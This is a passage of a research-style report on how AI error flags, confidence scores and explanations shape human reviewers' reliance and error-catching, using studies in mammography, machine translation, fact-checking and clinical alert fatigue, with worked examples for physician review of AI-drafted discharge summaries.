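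In signal detection terms, these averages give a sensitivity (d′) between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so the groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The criterion (c) is roughly 0.4 with the full article, 0.1 with passages and 1.2 with explanations. The explanations seem mainly to have made people demand much more evidence before calling an answer wrong.

In the earlier example of a hundred claims, five of them wrong, a physician who behaved like the explanation group would catch two errors and reject two correct claims. If she behaved like the passage group, she would catch four errors and reject about 15 correct claims. Her accuracy would be about 95% with explanations and 84% with passages, but she would leave three errors in the signed summaries with explanations and one with passages. If rejecting a claim only means looking it up in the chart, the passages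 are probably the better choice.

The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The researchers prompted the language model to justify each answer, although when an answer was wrong, it sometimes explained why instead. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A checker prompted to judge whether the answer was correct would presumably mislead people less often. The explanation group also couldn't open the article, so participants who doubted an explanation had no other source to check.

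Other experiments support the distinction between evidence and argument. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, so an explanation can expose an error if the reader notices a flaw in it.

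An explanation can also raise people's confidence without improving their answers. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, which made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

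How easily people can reach the evidence also matters. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put two source documents for each claim in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64% of its 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Far fewer people clicked on the links to outside pages used in earlier studies. Written explanations reduced the share of participants who opened every document from 83% to 55–57%. They didn't significantly change how often people relied on the AI, perhaps because the evidence was still only a click away.

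### Two suggestions instead of one verdict

A display can also offer more than one answer, so the reviewer has to choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. For each question, people saw the two most likely answers according to GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation.

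The researchers tested the suggestions on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence. The model answered 37.7% of them correctly. People answered 28.4% correctly alone and 38.3% with the suggestions, which is about one question more than the model.

Most of the improvement came on questions where the model's preferred answer was right. Accuracy on those rose by 17.4 percentage points, or about eight questions out of 46. Where the model's preferred answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, or about four questions out of 76, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, which seems too strong because people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they had done alone. The suggestions mostly helped people when the model was right and did little to help them catch its mistakes.

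The researchers also noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, people used the suggestions as a shortcut. A list of alternatives may therefore affect reviewers much as a single verdict does, unless its layout gives both answers equal weight.

Another approach split each question into parts and gave people the parts the model was least sure of. This helped on some tasks but not on the three sets of questions about deception. There, the software produced parts about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A claim-by-claim display can fail in the same way when the problem lies outside the individual claims.

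### Experienced radiologists

Most of these participants were members of the public, and specialists should find it easier to overrule a wrong verdict. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose results for the least and most experienced readers appeared earlier, tested this with 27 radiologists. The supposed AI system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast-imaging findings.

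Radiologists with moderate experience chose the correct category for 81.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, the latter little better than beginners. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Experience did offer some protection, since suggestions that were too high shifted the least experienced readers' ratings significantly further from the truth than the other groups' ratings.

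The study's design probably made the suggestions more persuasive than they would be in a clinic, because the first ten were all correct and gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before the errors began. All 27 radiologists saw suggestions, so the study did not measure how they would have rated the same images alone. Only five were very experienced. Even so, the falls are too large to dismiss, and they occurred on a task that is part of the radiologists' regular work.

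Eye tracking suggests that radiologists also look less carefully when an AI wrongly indicates that there is no cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report on another study, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI made this error, and they looked at those cases less often and for less time.

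A percentage can mislead people as much as a category. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description included an "AI estimated malignancy risk", given as a percentage with a short interpretation. The percentage is close to an overall score because it covers the whole case. Half the time it was wrong, differing by 33 to 80 percentage points from the version that matched expert opinion.

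| Share of cases in which trainees recommended the right management | AI figure right | AI figure wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Junior trainees, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Junior trainees, cancers | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Senior trainees, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Senior trainees, cancers | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The senior trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, recognised when the AI estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in the estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for juniors.

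The wrong risk figures hardly swayed the seniors, unlike the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, perhaps because the materials differed. The trainees read reports that already described the abnormality in words, while the radiologists had to find it in an image. A risk figure that is wrong by 40 points is also easy to distrust if the description plainly points to cancer. Each group had only ten people, too few to rule out a smaller effect on seniors.

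A physician has a harder time judging a discharge summary's risk figure, because she can't tell whether the figure is wrong until she has checked the summary's claims.

### When confidence figures help

In principle, confidence figures can help a reviewer decide when to accept a verdict. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 75% of the time. If the software's figures are calibrated, she should normally accept a verdict at 95% confidence and trust her own judgment over a verdict at 60%. Without the figures, she can't tell these verdicts apart. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release about the mammography experiment, lists confidence levels among the possible safeguards. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help with confidence scores led to more accurate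 medical diagnoses than AI help without them.

People can even learn to use figures that are badly calibrated. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

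| How the AI reported its confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 rounds | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher confidence meant more errors) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If c is the displayed confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

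log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)].

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to the figure. After each round, people adjusted both in proportion to how far the outcome differed from what they expected. At first, the average person treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. By the end, the group with the overconfident AI had learned that it was usually wrong when it showed middling confidence. Their b had fallen to −1.9 and their w had risen to about 2.8, so they treated 50% as about 13% and 90% as about 99%.

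These conditions were close to ideal. The figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who interpreted them perfectly would have been 97% accurate, and everyone got feedback within seconds. A physician who signs a discharge summary may never hear whether it contained an error, so she has little chance to learn what a 40% figure from the software means. Participants also couldn't check the AI's answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high figure would have discouraged them from checking.

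Without such feedback, calibration matters more. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found in experiments that overconfident figures led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfident figures led them to reject more good advice. In both cases, people benefited less from the AI's help than when the figures were well calibrated.

People also respond to uninformative confidence figures. Warren and colleagues had participants choose between using the AI's verdict on a claim and doing more research. By design, verdicts with high certainty were wrong just as often as verdicts with low certainty. Yet people used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the displayed certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. With only eight claims to judge, participants had little chance to discover that the certainty figures were uninformative.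 They still used right verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones only 35.7% of the time, probably because most of them read the evidence.

In other settings, people make little use of confidence. In the question-answering study in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which showing a model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree but did not by itself improve their decisions. In the paper's own experiment, decisions did improve after the researchers adjusted a calibrated model using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks and probabilities.

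Confidence figures therefore seem most useful when they are well calibrated, differ clearly between right and wrong answers, and come with enough feedback for people to learn what they mean. A hospital could measure the first two on its own summaries. Feedback would be harder to provide, because somebody would have to recheck signed summaries and tell physicians what they had missed.

### Using confidence to decide who judges

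Software can also use a checker's confidence to decide which sentences people review, without showing them the figure. Jain and colleagues accepted the checker's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. Several people judged each sentence without help. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the checker.

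| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI checker alone | 87.7% |
| Checker, with unaided people on the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| Checker, with people who saw search results and quotes on the 280 | 91.3% |
| Later wave: checker, with practised, unaided people on the 280 | 90.3% |
| Later wave: the same, with search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Later wave: the same, with the full fact-check and confidence figure | 88.9% |

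The increase from 87.7% to 89.3% means about 30 more correct sentences. The improvement may be slightly smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement.

The quotes may not account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. To collect enough judgments, the researchers let people who had taken part in earlier experiments join the quotes experiment, and they acknowledge that this practice may have raised the score.

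Results from the later wave support that suspicion. By then, unaided people were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full fact-check with its confidence figure lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. As people got better at the task, the checker's evidence helped them less, and following its verdicts was more likely to make them less accurate.

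Routing by confidence also worked much less well on other tasks. When Xu and colleagues tried it on 952 questions, accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to only 69.3%, a difference far too small for their experiment to confirm. The gain was limited partly because the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. The model's confidence was also similar for right and wrong answers, and on the questions about deception it predicted errors no better than chance.

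Sending doubtful cases to people therefore helps only if the score can identify those cases and people judge them better than the AI does. People's advantage over the AI can also change with practice. A hospital that chose a display by testing it on physicians new to the software would need to test it again a few months later, because the verdicts that helped them at first might by then be making their judgments worse.

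## Experiments that compare the two designs directly

Most experiments so far tested either flags or overall scores but not both, and they used different people, tasks and detectors, so their results are hard to compare. A few showed similar people the same AI output with different amounts of detail about what might be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues came closest to a direct test, with the three displays of medical answers described near the beginning of this report.

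### One medical answer with three levels of detail

The researchers analysed the responses of 192 people, 48 in each of four groups. Everyone answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory or with a quick search. With each question, they saw an answer written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of these answers were wrong, and their wording was the same for everyone.

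One group saw only the answer. The others also saw red shading on uncertain words, a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each reasoning step, or one uncertainty bar for the whole answer. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search Google from the same screen.

| | No uncertainty shown | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
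| Agreed with the AI, all questions | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 67.5% | 63.5% | 74.3% | 64.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

These figures come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between questions, so they differ slightly from the raw percentages quoted earlier for the group without a display.

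None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. The group with the whole-answer bar scored four points lower than the group with no display. That gap could be due to chance, but the researchers had planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a real difference of four points.

The word shading significantly raised agreement with the AI, by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, these averages give a criterion (c) of about 0.7 with the shading and 0.5 without it, and a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 and 0.9. The shading therefore seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept answers, although a flag is meant to make them doubt the marked words.

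A likely reason is that an answer with only a few dark words looks mostly safe, much as headlines without a warning did. *SpanUQ* warns of the same effect. Some participants in the medical experiment used the shading to decide where to check, while others found it distracting.

By the same calculation, sensitivity was only about 0.6 with the whole-answer bar. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how much agreement depended on whether the AI was right, so the lower sensitivity may not be real, though it would be a serious drawback if it were.

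### What people checked

People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also more likely to say that they had used the AI's answer. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking, which they see as a risk.

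However, people with the diagram searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). The group without a display showed no significant difference. The diagram may therefore have led people to skip mostly searches they didn't need, though this did not make their answers more accurate.

The direction of the fall in link-clicking is clearer than its size. Elsewhere the paper estimates that people with the diagram clicked links on 11.8% of questions when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, and those figures can't average 31.8%.

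The whole-answer bar may also have helped people decide when to check. They reported searching the internet for 51.2% of the questions the AI got wrong and 39.7% of those it got right. One participant wrote that at around 50% uncertainty, "I had to really dig". But checking often failed, and another participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

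The diagram and the bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but the word shading did not. This may have been an improvement, since people in every group were right only about two-thirds of the time but rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5. A physician who feels less sure of a draft might check it again or ask a colleague. Participants couldn't ask for help in the experiment, so it can't show whether lower confidence would have led to better decisions.

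### Other differences between the groups

The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word shading came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used figures the model generated when prompted. The researchers adjusted the reasoning steps' figures with a separate method. The diagram also sorted the reasoning into arguments for and against the main claim, which could help or mislead people regardless of the figures.

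Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences deliberately, arguing that each level of detail normally comes with its own method and display, and that forcing all three into one format would have been artificial. They also compared the displays side by side to remove obvious contradictions between them. The experiment is therefore useful to a company choosing among existing designs, but it does not show that the level of detail caused the differences in behaviour.

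How software displays scores can matter even when the level of detail stays the same. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared colouring every part of an answer, colouring only the parts that scored below a threshold, and showing a number for each part. The design significantly affected how much people said they trusted the answer and how easy they found it to check.

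The uncertainty figures in the medical experiment were also unreliable. The researchers used them largely as current methods produce them, without removing their overconfidence. Better figures might have improved accuracy. The participants did not work in medicine, so they could not easily judge a doubtful statement even after noticing it.

The task probably favoured the whole-answer bar, because people only had to answer yes or no. They didn't have to find the wrong claim and correct it, as a physician reviewing a discharge summary must.

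### A quality label for translated discharge instructions

In an earlier experiment, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to judge Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions. For each translation, the physicians decided whether they would give it to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

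All the physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 30 judged them again with a quality label for each sentence, and 35 with a translation back into English. The label came from a detector that gives each translation a score between −1 and 1. The researchers converted the score into one of three statements: the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it.

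They measured performance with confidence-weighted accuracy, which averages

+confidence/5 for a correct decision

−confidence/5 for a wrong one.

This measure penalizes a wrong decision made with full confidence five times as heavily as one made with the lowest confidence. It rose significantly with the quality label, from 11.2% to 19.6%. With the back-translation it rose from 7.9% to 8.6%, which was not significant. Seeing the sentences a second time can't explain much of the improvement, because both groups saw them twice.

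The order was reversed for the translations that could hurt someone. Here are four of the sentences.

| What the English sentence was about | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with the quality label | Correct decisions with the back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming epilepsy drugs after seizures | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
| Starting two antibiotics, with doses | High | 53% | 94% |
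| Surgeons having drained the patient's knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 40% | 89% |

The detector's misses probably explain much of this, since the physicians using it seem largely to have followed its labels. Three bilingual physicians judged that nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk. The detector rated two of those nine as consistent with the original and gave only two its worst label. Most physicians decided correctly on the life-threatening epilepsy translation, which got the worst label, but far fewer did on the two high-risk translations, which got the middle label.

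The experiment therefore shows the risk of weak detectors as much as the risk of overall scores. If the detector gave no sign of the wrong antibiotic instruction, highlights from the same detector could have missed it too. A back-translation is also closer to the search results and quotes that helped people check facts in the Google DeepMind experiment than to a flag, because it marks nothing and gives no verdict.

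The physicians with back-translations did better than the label group on bad translations but worse on good ones, as people do when they become more suspicious. Mehandru and colleagues picked sentences prone to errors, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. They cite earlier research in which only 8% of sentences translated into Chinese, and 2% of those translated into Spanish, carried a risk of clinically significant harm. At those rates, physicians would see many more good translations for every harmful one, so needless refusals would be a larger share of their mistakes. Refusing a good translation may still be much less harmful than giving a patient the wrong instructions for an antibiotic.

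Physicians were more confident about using the quality labels at work (2.6 out of 5) than about using Google Translate (1.6), even though the labels let more dangerous errors through. They wanted such software to provide both an overall verdict and flags. The features they most wanted were a yes-or-no indicator of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant categories of error.

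Ki and colleagues' later experiment on Spanish translations included highlights and back-translations but no score for the whole text. The two experiments also used different participants and different measures of success, so their results can't be combined to show whether highlights work better than a score.

### Text, scores and outlines on chest X-rays

Radiology software can name a suspected abnormality, give a confidence score and mark the location on the image. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, tested combinations of these elements, using findings from one commercial detector. Ten radiologists, two of them trainees, looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which showed a confirmed nodule. They read the images without AI and with each of three displays, with four weeks between readings to limit how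 much they remembered.

| Display | How well radiologists separated abnormal from normal X-rays (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, confidence score and marked location | 0.80 |

Only the plain text significantly improved performance. The score lowered average performance by as much as the text raised it, but the drop was not significant, perhaps because the score affected different radiologists differently. Eight of the ten radiologists nevertheless preferred the display that showed everything, which is another reason not to rely on users' preferences when judging a display.

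The last two rows give the closest comparison between flags and an overall score, because they differ only in whether the location was marked. Performance was 0.03 higher with the location, a small difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists had only 25 seconds for each image, which may have put the displays with more information at a disadvantage. The software showed the score and the location only when it predicted an abnormality. On other images, all three displays contained only text, so any effect of the score or the location had to come from the images where the software predicted an abnormality.

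*Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of displaying the same detector's marks. Five trainee radiologists read X-rays from 249 emergency patients three times, at least a month apart. Suspicious areas were marked with an outline and a confidence number, with a heat map whose colour showed the confidence, or with all of these together.

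| | Outline and number | Heat map | Both | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays identified | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 75.2% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |

The trainees identified significantly more abnormal X-rays with either kind of mark than with the outline and number, without significantly more false alarms. The difference was small, about five of the 162 abnormal X-rays per reader, but it came only from how the findings were drawn, since all three displays used the same findings and confidence scores. The displays in the medical-question experiment looked far less alike, so their appearance could have caused some of the differences between those groups.

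The trainees also rejected many correct marks. The detector alone identified far more abnormal X-rays than the trainees did with any display, but it raised more false alarms, so its overall accuracy was about the same as theirs. Overreliance was clearly not the trainees' main problem. Hong and colleagues included no condition without AI, so their results can't show how much any of the marks helped.

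A mark can also be accurate when the conclusion attached to it is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a comparison of written and visual explanations of AI advice in medical imaging, found that explanations helped people when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong. But correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong advice. Software that highlighted the discharge dose and showed the right chart entry, but wrongly concluded "supported", could mislead a physician in the same way.

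### Sentence labels and smaller targets

The user study in *U-Lens* came closer to holding the detector constant. Eighteen people each reviewed two long AI answers, one with every sentence labelled as having low, medium or high support, and the other with smaller targets marked, such as a date or a name. The same scoring model produced the labels and ranked most of the targets. People could make only five checks per answer, so they had to choose what to verify before passing the text to an imagined teammate.

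People finished in 22.3 minutes on average with the smaller targets, compared with 28.8 minutes with sentence labels. They also wasted fewer checks on correct text, an average of 0.13 out of five compared with 1.75. Their judgments about what they checked were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5%, but this difference was not significant.

These averages suggest a larger practical gain than the last comparison. If people judged correct and incorrect text equally well, five checks would find about 3.5 real errors with the smaller targets (4.87 × 0.725) and 2.0 with sentence labels (3.25 × 0.625). Improving the choice of what to check could therefore matter more than improving the accuracy of each judgment.

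The gain came partly from features other than the smaller marks. The tool also listed the targets in order of priority, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. The study compared two claim-level displays, and neither gave an overall score for the whole answer. The texts also contained many errors. With sentence labels, only about half of the items people inspected were correct, whereas nearly all the claims in a typical discharge summary would be.

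Several participants noticed a drawback of the narrower focus. One said they had not read the unmarked content very carefully, and another said they would never check a sentence the tool had left unmarked. The researchers did not separately measure how many errors people missed in unmarked text, and five checks left little chance to find them.

### An experiment that would isolate location

A better experiment would use one detector that estimates the probability of error for every claim in a discharge summary. The software would calculate the overall risk from those same probabilities and highlight every claim above a fixed threshold. Each draft would then appear in one of four versions, chosen at random:

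- the plain draft
- the draft with "risk of error: 40%" at the top
- the draft with the doubtful claims highlighted
- the draft with both the figure and the highlights

The two designs can't contain exactly the same information, because the overall figure is calculated from ten claim probabilities that can't be recovered from it. Comparing the second version with the fourth solves most of this problem, since both give the physician the same figure and only the fourth shows her where to look. The highlights would have no explanations or verdicts, and the chart would be equally easy to open in every version.

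The reviewers should be physicians who normally write discharge summaries, and they should correct the drafts instead of answering yes or no. They should practise with the software before measurement begins, since the fact-checking experiments showed that the effect of a display can change as people improve. To give the overall score a fair test, some sessions should include twelve drafts but allow time to read only four.

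The researchers would need to count physicians' changes to wrong and correct claims separately, and split each count by whether the claim was highlighted. Otherwise, a display that helped physicians fix highlighted doses but led them to overlook other errors might seem to have no effect. Omissions would need their own count because highlights can't mark them.

Realistic error rates are the most expensive requirement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of errors caught from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each display needs roughly

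n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

errors. A rise from 60% to 70% would require about 350 errors per display. If 5% of claims are wrong and each summary has ten claims, that means about 700 summaries.

Errors without a highlight are rarer still. Suppose the detector misses one error in five. For each display, a study would then need about 380 unhighlighted errors, or roughly 3,800 summaries, to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of these errors that physicians catch. At 15 seconds per claim, reading those summaries would take about 160 hours. These numbers would be higher in practice, because errors reviewed by the same physician are not independent. The four-version design saves some of this work, because every draft with highlights, with or without the figure, helps measure the highlights' average effect.

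Given these numbers, it makes sense that researchers use questions where half the answers are wrong. But people search differently when errors are rare, as the mammogram experiments showed, so adding errors would change the behaviour under study. A cheaper plan would be to run most of the experiment with more errors than usual, then repeat the most important comparison at the realistic rate. Using archived summaries instead of live ones would let the researchers plant wrong doses without putting patients at risk.

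## False alarms and alert fatigue

In the experiment with medical questions, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Software that writes discharge summaries would have to make far fewer errors for a hospital to keep using it. When errors are rare, even a good detector flags far more correct claims than wrong ones, and a physician who keeps checking flags and finding nothing wrong may stop checking.

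### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a hospital's software checks 100 discharge summaries of ten claims each, and 2% of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The software flags 90% of the wrong claims (18 of 20) and 10% of the correct ones (98 of 980). Only 18 of its 116 flags mark real errors, a precision of 15.5%.

In general, with b again standing for the base rate and r and f for the shares of wrong and correct claims flagged,

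precision = br / [br + (1 − b)f].

The same detector would look much better in a typical experiment, where more of the claims are wrong. Its precision is 90% when half the claims are wrong, 32% when 5% are, and 8% when 1% are. Flags therefore become less reliable as drafts improve. If a new language model cut the share of wrong claims from 2% to 1%, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 5% to keep its precision at 15.5%.

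The false flags average about one per summary. If the detector's mistakes are independent, an error-free summary has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of having at least one, and about 71 of the 100 summaries would have a flag, although only about 18 would contain an error. If the false flags cluster in a few summaries, perhaps those with unusual abbreviations, more summaries would have no flags, but the physician would have just as many flags to check.

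### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

The hospital can reduce false flags by setting the detector to flag only the claims that look most doubtful. The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 claims if the detector's scores for correct and wrong claims followed two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a standard assumption in signal detection theory.

| Correct claims flagged | Errors flagged (of 20) | False flags | Precision | Error-free summaries with a flag |
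|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 65% |
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 40% |
| 2% | 14 | 20 | 41% | 18% |
| 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% | 10% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% removes about 31 false flags for every extra error the detector misses, while lowering it from 2% to 1% removes only about five. At 15 seconds per check, the first reduction saves the physician nearly eight minutes per extra missed error, and the second saves little more than a minute.

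Catching a wrong dose of a blood thinner is well worth even eight minutes, but catching a wrong telephone number may not be. A hospital could therefore set a lower threshold for doses than for contact details, instead of using one threshold for the whole summary.

### When a score sets off an alert

An overall score shown at the top of every draft does not raise false alarms in the same way until the hospital picks a cut-off, such as a 30% risk of error, above which the software shows a warning. The formula for precision then applies to summaries instead of claims.

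About 18 of the 100 summaries contain an error. If the software warned about 90% of those and 10% of the rest, it would give about 25 warnings, and 16 or 17 of them would be correct. That is a precision of 67%, far above the 15.5% for flags. The precision is higher only because a summary is much more likely than a single claim to contain an error.

Each warning also creates more work than a flag, because the physician has to check all ten claims. At 15 seconds per claim, following up all the warnings would take about an hour, compared with 29 minutes for all 116 flags. With either design, she would check about 18 of the 20 wrong claims. The flags have lower precision in this example but take about half the time, so precision alone is a poor way to compare the two designs.

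### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Psychologists studied false alarms long before hospitals had alert software. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes experiments in which people were less frightened by a threatened electric shock if an earlier threat had not been carried out. This weaker response after false alarms is now called the cry-wolf effect.

People also adjust how often they respond to alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or almost none.

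A physician who used probability matching would miss most of the errors that a sensitive detector flags. With 116 flags at 15.5% precision, she would check about 18 flags and, if she picked them at random, find about three errors. With the strictest threshold in the table, she would check 12 of 22 flags and find six or seven errors, even though the detector flags fewer errors in total. A real physician should do better than this with either threshold, because she can read the marked words and give priority to doses.

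False alarms and misses affect people differently. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both, while an aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did. For a discharge summary, lower reliance could be useful if it made the physician read the unmarked text more carefully, but the extra reading would take up the time that the flags were supposed to save.

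Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. This threshold applies to reliability and should not be treated as a minimum for precision. The detector in the example is 90% reliable in the sense that it judges 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly, yet most of its flags are false.

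Graded alarms can preserve some of the information that a single threshold loses. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested alarms that also showed how likely a problem was, and found that these alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. In the example, the software could show the 22 most doubtful claims in dark red and the other 94 flagged claims in pale red. About 55% of the dark flags would be right, but only about 6% of the pale ones. A busy physician could check the dark flags first, then the pale ones if she had time.

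### Where the 49 to 96% figure comes from

The largest body of evidence on alert fatigue concerns software that warns clinicians about drug allergies, interactions and doses as they prescribe. Articles often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of these alerts. That range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers. Only nine of the papers gave override rates, and those dated from 2000 to 2004.

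The two ends of the range come from particular kinds of alert, according to the full text of the review, which van der Sijs (2009) included in her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The 49% is the lowest override rate for definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate rose to 73% over five years. The 96% is for interactions of medium severity in Boston primary care.

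Some override rates in the review fall below the range. In one hospital, clinicians overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts. That may be because a prescriber can correct a dose immediately, whereas an interaction often involves two drugs that the patient needs. If so, the result is encouraging for flags on doses.

More recent studies have found rates near or above the top of the range. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital and found that clinicians had overridden 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved related drugs.

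People can also disregard alerts about severe risks. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced about half of these alerts.

### Too many alerts, or the same ones again

Alert fatigue could arise because clinicians have too much to sort through at once or because they respond less to alerts they see repeatedly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for signs of both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

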